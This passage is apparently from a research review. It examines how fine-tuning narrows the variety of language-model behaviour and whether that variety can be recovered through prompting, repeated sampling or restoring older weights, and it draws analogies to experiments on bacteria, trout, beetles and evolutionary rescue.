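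A useful test for this question measured how much poems by Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, differed in meaning at each stage of its training, on a scale where 100% is the maximum. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct prompts, the model scored 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it scored around 30% at every stage. After DPO, verbalized sampling retained 66.8% of the base model's variety, compared with 23.8% for direct prompts.

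DPO halved the variety of poems under direct prompts but barely affected it under verbalized sampling, so prompting can seemingly still recover most of the variety that DPO removed. Verbalized sampling did not reverse the earlier drop from 45% in the base model to 30% after supervised fine-tuning. Part of that drop may not be a real loss, since a base model's poems can differ because some of them are bad. The comparison also somewhat favors verbalized sampling, because a model that writes five poems in one response can avoid repeating itself, which it can't do across separate requests.

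The recovered variety has some practical value. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 math questions each, then fine-tuned smaller models on them. Questions from direct prompts lowered the smaller models' average accuracy from 32.8% to 30.6%, while questions from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%. Requesting several questions at a time, without probabilities, raised it to 34.3%. Jokes showed a similar pattern when human raters scored their variety on a four-point scale, with averages of 1.83 for direct prompts, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for verbalized sampling.

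The probabilities may therefore matter less than the request for several answers. In April 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that simply asks for every answer the model can think of. Their measure, *diversity coverage*, adds up the quality of all the distinct answers and divides by the best possible total. The table shows the results for 50 answers per question:

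| | Llama 8B, fixed answers | Llama 8B, open-ended | GPT-4o, fixed answers | GPT-4o, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all answers | 88.6% | 10.0% | 89.8% | 11.0% |
| List all answers with probabilities | 89.8% | 9.2% | 84.3% | 8.7% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 79.2% | 9.1% | 68.6% | 7.3% |

Adding probabilities helped slightly in one case and hurt in three. The earlier results may still hold, since Zhang and colleagues measured differences among poems and stories, where probabilities may help more than in short lists. But this finding suggests that the main benefit comes from requesting many answers in one response, although Liu and colleagues found that as models listed more answers at once, the answers became shorter and their average quality fell.

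### When a prompt has to supply the first step

General prompts do little to reverse other losses. Karouzos and colleagues found that turning off Olmo's written reasoning restored little of its variety on most tasks. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* tests this more precisely with Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers, such as 4, 5, 7 and 9, into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, such as 24. A program can list every solution, so the researchers knew exactly which ones a model had stopped finding.

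They grouped solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operation, such as "4 ×". The chance of solving a puzzle with a given opening is

P(start with the opening) × P(finish correctly, given the opening)

Fine-tuning could make a model less likely to start a solution or less able to finish it. In one training run, a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 5% at an early checkpoint to 29% at the end, while the share of all valid solutions it found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%. When given openings it rarely used, the final model finished a solution of that kind 21% of the time, compared with 2% without help. The early checkpoint did so 11% of the time from the same openings. Training had therefore made the model better at finishing these solutions but much less likely to start them.

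Neither asking the model to use a different method nor forcing it to use a different operation recovered the missing solutions. Raising the sampling temperature lowered accuracy. Only someone who already knew how these solutions began could prompt the model to produce them. In a new situation, the system often has to work out how a solution begins.

### The dispute over many attempts

Sampling a model hundreds of times can reveal rare behaviors without changing the prompt or the weights. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this method to test whether RL with verifiable rewards gives models new abilities. They compared models from before and after training on math, programming and image-based problems, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the starting models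 usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts.

The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which were among those 23. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not. The starting model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. The researchers concluded that current training makes existing solutions more likely but does not teach fundamentally new ones.

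In a small sample checked by hand, lucky guesses do not explain the base model's advantage. A wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number, so the researchers checked the reasoning for the hardest AIME problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid argument for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six.

Their measurements during training show how the advantage arose. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on new competition problems:

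| | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The length of training seems to matter a lot. Most of the improvement on a single attempt came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss at 256 attempts came later. At step 150, the six RL algorithms scored between 67.0% and 69.7% at 256 attempts, so some were slightly ahead of the base model. On an easier set of problems, all six were ahead. Even these data therefore don't support the claim that base models consistently score higher with many attempts.

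*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* builds its reply on this point. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, raising p slightly increases pass@k at the rate

k·(1 − p)^(k − 1)

For k = 256, the rate is about 198 when p is 0.001 but less than a trillionth when p is 1/8. Training typically samples eight attempts per problem. Once one succeeds, p is probably large enough that further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate probability on the usual solution. The paper calls this *overtraining*. The argument applies to most problems with an observed success, but not all. For example, a problem with p = 0.005 has a 4% chance of yielding a success in eight attempts, even though its pass@256 is only 72%.

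Between epochs 5 and 20 of training, the average score on two hard math tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts (pass@256). Updating the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised its pass@256 on difficult tests above the base model's. Because every sampled answer to these problems was wrong, the updates could only lower the probability of those answers. The usual decline at 256 attempts therefore results at least partly from which problems developers keep training on.

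Another reply, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), argues that RL can improve the small steps of a solution until the model can string together sequences that the base model could not. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.6% of the time. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the problem about 35% of the time. The base model would also have found the solution with enough attempts, so calling this a new skill or a more reliable old one is partly a choice of words. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the current consensus as a compromise in which RL mostly sharpens a model's choices where the base model already succeeds, but may also add behaviors near the limit of what the base model can do.

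The Countdown results from August 2026 show that the choice of baseline can hide narrowing. At 256 attempts, the base model solved 23% of puzzles, the checkpoint after 50 steps solved 60%, and the final model solved 39%. The final model had lost much of what it could do at step 50, but comparing it only with the base model would suggest that training had expanded its abilities. Fewer than 3% of the base model's answers were in a valid format, so early training probably made existing ability visible before later training narrowed it.

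Whoever is right about new abilities, success within 256 attempts is a poor guide to what a system will do on a single attempt. A behavior with a 1% chance of appearing on each attempt has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256. In the table above, the base model is ahead after 256 attempts, but the final model is almost three times as likely to succeed on the first.

Letting a model make many attempts also helps only if something can recognize the right one. A program can check a math answer, but a robot arm may have to hit an obstacle repeatedly to learn which route is open. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to probe the limits of a model's reasoning, not its practical usefulness. Pass@k can show that fine-tuning has not erased a behavior without showing that the behavior is ready for use.

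### Restoring some of the old weights

Restoring part of the base model may recover a behavior that general prompts can't. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) took models that had been through instruction and preference training and replaced a block of neighboring layers with the corresponding layers from the pretrained version. They call this *selective layer restoration*. The hybrid is the same size as the tuned model, takes the same compute to run and needs no further training.

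To choose the block, they tried every possible one on a simple task, such as picking a random number from 0 to 5. For each hybrid, they measured two things:

- validity, the total probability of the allowed answers
- variety, the entropy of the choice among those answers

They then selected the block of layers with the greatest variety among those that kept at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's validity. The search took up to an hour on one processor. The selected blocks were layers 12 to 17 for Llama 3.1 8B and layers 17 to 27 for Gemma 2 9B.

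Across jokes, poems and stories from three models, restoration raised variety by an average of 42.5% and lowered a language model judge's quality ratings by 2.1%. Averaging all the weights of the old and new models raised variety by only 27.3% and lowered the ratings by 6.0%. The benefit also depended on which layers were restored. On questions with many right answers, restoring the same number of layers at the start of Llama made almost no difference, while restoring that many at the end lowered the share of correct answers from 99% to 90%.

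Their results with verbalized sampling help distinguish answers that prompting can elicit from answers that can be restored. They asked each model questions such as "Name a national park in the United States" and collected 128 answers to each. Coverage is the share of known correct answers that appeared at least once, and precision is the share of the model's answers that were correct.

| | Llama coverage | Llama precision | Gemma coverage | Gemma precision |
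|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 20% | 99% | 10% | 99% |
| With verbalized sampling | 37% | 95% | 19% | 93% |
| With restored layers | 46% | 97% | 31% | 98% |
| With both | 64% | 92% | 36% | 92% |

The prompt alone almost doubled coverage in both models, which means prompting could recover many of the missing answers. Restoring layers recovered more, and doing both recovered the most. A better prompt, such as a request to list every national park, might still have produced some of the extra answers.

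Restoration also helped with grade-school math problems that the fine-tuned model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next word. Llama's success rate rose from 4.5% to 15.4% with one attempt and from 66% to 95% with 64 attempts. The comparison favors any altered model, because the researchers selected problems that the fine-tuned model had failed, so it doesn't show that the hybrid is better at math in general.

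The Qwen results are less reliable. The paper restores layers 12 to 27 of Qwen2.5-7B in one test and the last 16 layers in another. The model has 28 layers numbered from 0, so these are the same layers, yet the paper gives a precision of 98% for one test and 70% for the other. The variety scores for Qwen's poems and stories are also identical, which looks like a copying error. The Llama and Gemma results support the main finding without Qwen's.

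*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* found a smaller recovery in Countdown. Blending layers 20 to 28 of a late checkpoint with the weights from step 50 increased the share of solutions found by 37%, without lowering single-attempt accuracy. A 37% increase on the final model's 11% would give about 15%, less than half of the 34% at step 50. Blending therefore restored some of the missing solutions, but not most of them.

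Both methods reuse weights from an earlier model. They show that the remaining fine-tuned layers can still work with those weights, but not that the fine-tuned model kept the behavior in its own weights. Zhang, Wang and Soh also tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may respond differently.

### Skills lost on other tasks

Fine-tuning on one task can also damage unrelated skills, an effect called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting supervised fine-tuning and online RL cause. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, chemistry questions or using software tools, then tested it on general knowledge, programming and other skills. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot model, to pick up a can in simulation, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

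The researchers trained dozens of models with each method, RL and supervised fine-tuning, using different settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old skills. The RL runs rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. In all four cases, RL kept more of the old skills at the same level of success on the new task. The difference was greatest in math, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of old skills.

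To find out why, the researchers used a network small enough to train many times. It first learned to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing. Fine-tuning then taught it to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Many solutions were therefore equally good, but some were much closer to the original network than others. RL tended to find a solution close to the original, while supervised fine-tuning moved the network toward whatever labels the researchers had chosen.

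The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, measured only on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well. Supervised fine-tuning on correct labels chosen to keep the small network as close as possible to its starting point caused even less forgetting than RL, which is good evidence that how far the policy moves matters more than the type of algorithm.

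Online RL stays close to the original model because it learns from the model's own answers. In a further test on the chemistry questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO. SimPO, a preference method, forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning when it learned from fixed answers written by other models. DPO usually learns from fixed answers too, so it may forget more than RLHF with online sampling. But Shenfeld and colleagues did not test DPO, which, unlike SimPO, includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

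These findings are consistent with the evidence that RL narrows a model, because forgetting affects other tasks while narrowing affects the ways a model can do the trained task. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the policy closest to the original that always succeeds removes every failing behavior and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a robot arm chooses routes A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and C fails in training. The closest perfect policy uses A 67% of the time, B 33% and C never. This policy could keep the arm's ability to open drawers but remove the route it would need if something later blocked A and B.

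The theory is also incomplete because its proof concerns reverse KL divergence, while forward KL was the better predictor. Forward KL is infinite if a policy drops any behavior completely. Real training also may not keep the two-to-one ratio between A and B, since ordinary gradient steps favor the more common route.

An agent trained with RL can also forget an old skill badly if it doesn't visit the situations where it needs that skill. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk et al., 2024) describes how this happens. Suppose a pretrained robot can already do the second half of a task but not the first. Early in fine-tuning, it keeps failing the first half, so it doesn't reach the second. Its weights change in the meantime, and by the time it reaches the second half, it may no longer be able to do it. In the dungeon game NetHack, adding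 standard methods for retaining old knowledge helped an agent score over 10,000 points, about twice the previous best for a neural network.

*RL's Razor* also tested models on inputs absent from fine-tuning, yet RL did little damage there. This may be because those models started out fairly competent at the new task and had to change less. If so, RL protects old skills only while it keeps the policy close to its starting point.

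Neither study establishes that the forgotten skills were erased. Both measured a drop in performance, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they still cannot explain how a large shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge. A good prompt, restoring some of the old weights, or training on a few examples might bring the skills back.

### Switching without retraining

Asking a model for several answers restores much of the variety that preference fine-tuning removes from writing and short answers. Solutions that verifiable-reward RL has made improbable are harder to recover. They return when someone supplies the first step, and a few return when engineers blend in earlier weights. Skills lost on other tasks are the most likely to have been erased, but researchers can't be confident of this until they run the relearning test.

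A deployed system can use a behavior that requires prompting only if something triggers the prompt. An assistant could have a standing instruction to list several approaches whenever its first one fails, but this would take extra time and might lower the quality of each approach. If its usual method produces a plausible wrong answer, the assistant may not notice the failure and may never try the others.

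Restoring a behavior requires preparation. Engineers could build a hybrid model in advance and load it when the main one fails, but this takes extra memory and they must still detect the failure. A steered policy, like the one for Longhini and colleagues' robot arm, needs no second model because engineers can switch off the steering.

During training, developers can also make alternative behaviors easier to call up later. *Forty Shades of Blue* trains a single model with numbered tokens, each of which leads to a different kind of high-quality output. After a failure, a controller could try each token in turn without knowing in advance what the right behavior is. As with Kumar and colleagues' agents, though, the set can include only behaviors that seemed good enough during training.

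## Experiments and field studies on living populations

Biologists can keep a population in one environment for thousands of generations and then test what it can still do elsewhere. They can also start populations with different amounts of variation, change the conditions and count the survivors. These experiments bear on fine-tuning only by analogy, but they include long selection in narrow conditions and sudden, potentially lethal changes, both of which are rare in studies of models. They support parts of the hypothesis, although one of the best-known results changed a lot when other researchers remeasured it.

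### Bacteria that ate only glucose

In 1988, Richard Lenski's laboratory started 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* with glucose as their only usable food. Every day, the researchers move 1% of each population to fresh glucose, where it grows back over six or seven generations. Bacteria that grow faster on glucose take over, and the ability to use any other food seems to give them no advantage.

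Cooper (2000), in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, tested how well the bacteria used other foods after 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 generations. Each food was placed in a separate small well with a dye that reacts when cells respire. Of the 64 foods that gave reliable readings, most or all of the populations had become worse at using 9 by generation 2,000 and 16 by generation 10,000. The number was still 16 at generation 20,000.

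A population can lose an unused ability in two ways. In a *trade-off*, which biologists call antagonistic pleiotropy, a mutation that improves growth on glucose harms the use of another food. In *neglect*, which they call mutation accumulation, a mutation that breaks the unused ability does not affect growth on glucose, so selection does not remove it.

Cooper reasoned that trade-offs should cause losses early, while the bacteria are adapting fastest, and should cause the same losses in many populations. Neglect should cause scattered losses at a steady rate, with much greater losses in *mutators*, populations whose DNA repair has failed and whose mutation rate is about 100 times higher. The losses came early, many populations shared them, and the three long-standing mutators had not lost significantly more than the others. Cooper concluded that trade-offs were the main cause.

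The clearest example was ribose, a sugar that all 12 populations lost the ability to use within 2,000 generations. Deletions had removed the genes for it, and bacteria with such a deletion and no other mutation grew slightly better on glucose. Even here, the trade-off only partly explains the loss, because these deletions also happened unusually often and could spread alongside more helpful mutations.

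Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, found a serious problem with the dye test. Its readings for *glucose* had fallen too, although the bacteria had become about 70% fitter on glucose by generation 20,000. They therefore measured growth directly, and found that the dye readings explained only 18% of the variation in growth rates. They also tested bacteria from generation 50,000. In this table, each count is one strain on one food, compared with the ancestor:

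| Strains | Grew faster | Grew slower or not at all | Share that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 20,000, ordinary mutation rate | 118 | 58 | 33% |
| Generation 20,000, mutators | 47 | 41 | 47% |
| Generation 50,000, ordinary mutation rate | 80 | 52 | 39% |
| Generation 50,000, mutators | 39 | 115 | 75% |

After 20,000 generations on glucose, the bacteria had improved on other foods more often than they had declined, even though Leiby and Marx had mostly picked foods on which the dye test showed losses. Widespread decline appeared only by generation 50,000, and mainly in mutators. This suggests that neglect was the main cause of the decline, though trade-offs played a role in particular cases such as ribose. In a later commentary, *The Origins of Specialization*, Cooper notes that the best-studied strain from the first 2,000 generations had 171 relative gains and only 32 losses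 in the dye test.

At generation 50,000, five of the seven mutator strains had declined on nearly every food other than glucose. One of the two exceptions had become a mutator late. The other still uses other foods because it lives partly on material from its neighbors' dead cells. Leiby and Marx caution that researchers would have to engineer the mutations one at a time to know for certain which losses were trade-offs.

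The environment also contained food other than glucose. The bacteria used up the glucose within hours and spent the rest of each day in their own waste, which included acetate. Growth on acetate improved more consistently than growth on any other alternative food. Incidental use may therefore have preserved some abilities that the experimenters did not intend to select for.

Researchers could not easily predict which abilities would be lost. *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* describes the usual expectation, that adapting to one food interferes least with the use of foods the cell processes similarly. Leiby and Marx tested several versions of this idea against a model of the bacterium's metabolism and found no significant relationship.

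Many of the lost abilities were also recoverable. The bacteria had evolved at 37°C, and mutator strains had completely lost the ability to grow in 61 combinations of strain and food. At 30°C, they grew in 35 of the 61, probably because accumulated mutations make proteins unstable and the lower temperature makes them more stable. These abilities resemble behaviors that a fine-tuned model shows only with the right prompt, since a change in conditions restored them without any change to the genes.

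### Trade-offs and neglect in a fine-tuned model

The bacterial experiments are relevant to the claim that narrowing removes competent behaviors, but they provide little evidence about alternative ways of acting in a single situation. A policy's probabilities have to add up to 1, so a robot arm can go left more often only by taking other routes less often. But a bacterium can grow faster on glucose without growing more slowly on acetate.

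The closer comparison is with skills a model needs in other situations, such as a robot's ability to open drawers after it has trained to pick up cans. If learning the new task necessarily damages the old skill, developers have to trade one off against the other. If the damage occurs because fine-tuning leaves out the old task, a little practice on that task during fine-tuning might prevent it with almost no drawback. Shenfeld and colleagues' small digit network seems closer to the second case, because some solutions to the new task caused much less forgetting than others that performed just as well.

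Timing might help distinguish the two causes, since damage from neglect should continue after the reward levels off. Yue and colleagues' runs fit that pattern, but overtraining, which is not random decay, would produce it too. Fine-tuning has no steady equivalent of mutation, so any damage to an unused skill has to come from the updates for the current task. As a result, 50,000 generations of bacteria don't correspond to any particular number of training steps.

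### Trout raised in hatcheries

Hatcheries breed fish in captivity and release the young, which later return to spawn in the wild. In 2007, Araki and colleagues published a comparison of steelhead trout from the Hood River in Oregon that had two wild parents with others that had one wild parent and one from a hatchery. According to *On the reproductive success of early-generation hatchery fish in the wild*, which reviews the work, fish with a hatchery parent produced only 55–60% as many offspring in the wild as fish with two wild parents. Both groups had grown up in the same hatchery, so the difference was probably genetic.

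Trade-offs seem to explain this better than neglect. *Offspring of first-generation hatchery steelhead trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) grow faster* notes that hatchery steelhead do worse than wild fish in the river but much better as breeding stock in the hatchery. Neglect could explain the poor results in the river, but not the improvement in captivity. Researchers still don't know which traits hatcheries select for, so it is hard to change hatchery conditions to prevent the harm.

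Later studies qualify the result. *Broodstock History Strongly Influences Natural Spawning Success in Hatchery Steelhead (Oncorhynchus mykiss)* also found large differences in spawning success between fish with more and fewer hatchery parents, in the Wenatchee River. But some of the hatchery parents may have come from an older captive stock, so the differences may have built up over many generations instead of one. *Supportive breeding boosts natural population abundance with minimal negative impacts on fitness* followed Chinook salmon for 13 years, using genetic data from 7,481 fish. When the years were pooled, hatchery fish showed no significant disadvantage apart from one difference among males. In some individual years, however, the researchers could have detected only a very large difference, of around 50%.

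A hatchery program can also help a population despite any genetic harm it does. Berejikian and Van Doornik (2018), in *Increased natural reproduction and genetic diversity*, monitored steelhead for 17 years. In the generation after one population's hatchery program ended, its number of nests was 2.6 times its earlier level, while four populations without a program stayed level or declined. The increase shows that the program had not ruined the population, though it doesn't show that each fish was as fit as a wild one.

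The trout results are evidence that selection in sheltered conditions can quickly make a population do worse in harsh ones. They are weaker evidence that the trout lost some of their behavioral repertoire, because the researchers counted offspring, not different ways of surviving. A change in the average of one trait, such as boldness, could produce the same result with no loss of variety. The river is also the environment the trout's ancestors had adapted to, so releasing the trout there is more like testing a fine-tuned model on tasks it learned before fine-tuning than giving it a new problem.

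A hatchery program for delta smelt, a small, endangered Californian fish, is closer to the loss of a repertoire. *Loss of plasticity in maturation timing after ten years of captive spawning* found that the captive fish had become less able to adjust when they mature in response to conditions, as a robot arm adjusts by moving right when it detects a box on the left. Selection for life in the hatchery and the absence of selection from the wild can each cause such changes, and both can happen at once.

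### Beetles on a new food

None of these studies varied how much diversity a population had before conditions changed. Agashe (2009), in *The Stabilizing Effect of Intraspecific Genetic Variation on Population Dynamics*, did this with red flour beetles, using four strains that had lived on wheat flour in the laboratory for about 250 generations. Each population started with 120 adults from one, two, three or all four strains, which could interbreed. Some populations stayed on wheat, some moved to corn and some had a patch of each. Agashe counted the beetles every two weeks for about eight generations and recorded these extinctions:

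| Habitat | One strain | Two or three strains | Four strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 6 of 18 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 5 |
| Wheat and corn | 4 of 19 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 5 |
| Corn | 16 of 18 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 5 |

The benefit of variety was largest on corn, the only habitat where it was statistically significant when Agashe analyzed each habitat separately. But most of the populations that survived on corn were shrinking fast, so lasting eight generations did not mean they had recovered.

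Variety seems to have helped for different reasons in different habitats. On wheat, populations of one strain, Pak-3, were as large and stable as the four-strain mixtures, probably because its genes took over in the mixtures. Anyone who knew this in advance could have used Pak-3 alone. With both foods available, the mixtures did better than any single strain.

Agashe suspects that interbreeding produced better combinations of genes. This is plausible because the strains had different strengths on corn. Pak-3 females laid 5.4 eggs a day, of which 54% survived to adulthood, while Col-2 females laid only 1.5, of which 86% survived. Offspring that combined Pak-3's egg-laying rate with Col-2's survival rate would do better than either parent strain. Agashe did not test this directly, and crossing long-isolated strains can also improve health by masking harmful mutations.

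Follow-up work found narrower benefits than the extinction counts might suggest. *Effects of founding genetic variation on adaptation to a novel resource* reports that greater initial genetic variety sped up improvement in the number of eggs laid, but not in egg survival or larval development time. *Dietary niche and population dynamic feedbacks in a novel habitat* found that variety had no significant effect on how far the beetles expanded their diet, though more varied populations were again larger and more stable.

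These experiments are direct evidence for the last of the four claims about fine-tuning, that variety present before a shift can help afterward. They don't show that selection had removed the variety, because Agashe set its level by hand. The beetles also kept breeding and evolving on the new food, so a mixture of strains resembles a collection of different models that continues to train after the change much more than it resembles a single model with frozen weights.

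### Rescue by a few survivors

*Evolutionary rescue* happens when a population that is heading for extinction adapts fast enough to survive. The population typically shrinks as vulnerable individuals die, then grows again as resistant ones multiply. *Evolutionary Rescue* (Bell, 2017) reviews the evidence, including an experiment published in 2009 in which Bell and Gonzalez exposed hundreds of yeast populations to normally lethal amounts of salt. Larger populations recovered more often because they were more likely to contain a few resistant cells, and recovery could take as little as 25 generations.

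If a fraction f of cells is resistant, a population of N cells contains at least one resistant cell with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. This is the formula for pass@k, with cells in place of attempts. *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* reports that 3 of 47 small bacterial populations survived a dose of antibiotic, compared with 25 of 48 populations with 7.5 times the volume. These results allow a rough check of the formula. If survival depended only on having at least one resistant cell, the small populations' survival rate of 6% would imply a rate of about 39% for the large ones. The actual rate was 52%, which is reasonably close given that only three small populations survived.

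Resistant individuals may already be present or may arise by mutation during the decline. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, work out when each source matters more. In a simplified version, a population of N individuals shrinks by a fraction r each generation, and each individual has a chance u of being a new resistant mutant. Before the population disappears, it produces about

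N·u·[1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = N·u/r

new mutants, compared with N·f that were there from the start. Existing variation therefore contributes more whenever f is greater than u/r. With a million individuals, u at one in ten million and r at 0.5, the population can expect only 0.2 new mutants. If one individual in 100,000 was already resistant, it starts with ten.

This supports the claim that rare alternatives can be valuable after a shift, but their value depends on reproduction. One resistant yeast cell can multiply until it refills a flask, but a frozen policy that produces the right behavior once in a million attempts will not produce it any more often after it succeeds. Further training could make the behavior more common, though ordinary policy gradients amplify rare behaviors very slowly, as the coin-matching game showed.

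Bell also describes experiments that more closely resemble fine-tuning followed by distribution shift. Populations of the alga *Chlamydomonas* that had already adapted to one hostile environment were more likely to die out under a different stress than populations from benign conditions. Yeast populations that had lived through starvation were more likely to go extinct immediately after a new stress, but those that survived the first shock were more likely to recover in later generations. Past selection can evidently weaken a population's immediate response and strengthen its ability to evolve. The immediate response matters more for a model that has to work immediately with fixed weights.

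Earlier exposure to a milder form of the *same* stress made baker's yeast more likely to survive lethal salt, but had no such effect on a closely related wild yeast. Very few *E. coli* populations survived a sudden full dose of an antibiotic, while most survived a slow increase. The slow increase let mutations build on one another, and the most resistant combination could evolve only through a particular sequence of less resistant ones.

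High mutation rates can also be beneficial. In one experiment, two mutator strains of *E. coli* survived antibiotic doses that always killed an ordinary strain. Mutation, which eroded unused abilities in Lenski's bacteria, can thus supply new ones in an emergency, so preserving old abilities and being able to find new ones are separate goals.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. *Evolutionary rescue in a changing world* (2014) describes unequivocal cases of rescue in the wild as rare, and Bell writes that populations under severe stress from human activity have failed much more often than they have recovered. The evidence is thin partly because rescue is hard to prove. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* explains that researchers would need many comparable populations, many generations and enough control over the environment to rule out that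 conditions simply improved.

The available field cases show both the value of existing variation and its limits. Plants that colonized soil contaminated by mining generally came from species that already varied in their tolerance of heavy metals, while populations without detectable variation usually failed to adapt. American chestnuts succumbed to an introduced fungus with little sign of evolving resistance, probably because trees reproduce so slowly. In Hawaii, a parasitic fly finds male crickets by their song, and the crickets escaped it by losing the ability to sing, through a mutation that spread within 20 generations.

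### Hidden variation in an RNA enzyme

A population that looks uniform may still contain cryptic variation. Some hidden variants might already suit a new environment, so selection could act on them immediately. Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011), in *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme*, tested whether cryptic variation helps populations adapt, using RNA molecules that speed up a chemical reaction. According to *Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations*, populations with a lot of cryptic variation adapted to a new chemical environment six times faster than populations with little.

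A similar experiment used bacteria carrying a gene for a yellow fluorescent protein. Researchers first let the gene collect mutations that did not affect its function, then selected for green fluorescence. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* reports that these mutations helped the populations evolve the new color.

These results are relevant to whether behaviors lost in fine-tuning are hard to recover, and they are a reason not to infer too much from uniform outputs. The comparison has the same limit as the one with the beetles, though, because the variation was spread across many different molecules and selection continued to act on them after the change.

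Strong selection may also reduce the robustness that lets hidden variation build up. Hayden, Weikert and Wagner (2012), in *Directional Selection Causes Decanalization in a Group I Ribozyme*, found that a population of RNA enzymes became less robust to mutation as it adapted to a new task, mainly because a fragile variant became dominant. Fine-tuning toward a reward is more like this kind of selection than like the quiet periods in which harmless mutations accumulate.

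Even among poor starting points, hidden differences can affect which one adapts best. In *Cryptic genetic variation shapes the adaptive evolutionary potential of enzymes*, Baier, Hong and colleagues (2019) evolved four related enzymes toward the same new function. One started with low fitness and ended with significantly higher fitness than the other three. Similarly, when a developer chooses which saved copy of a model to train further, the copy with the best current score may not adapt best.
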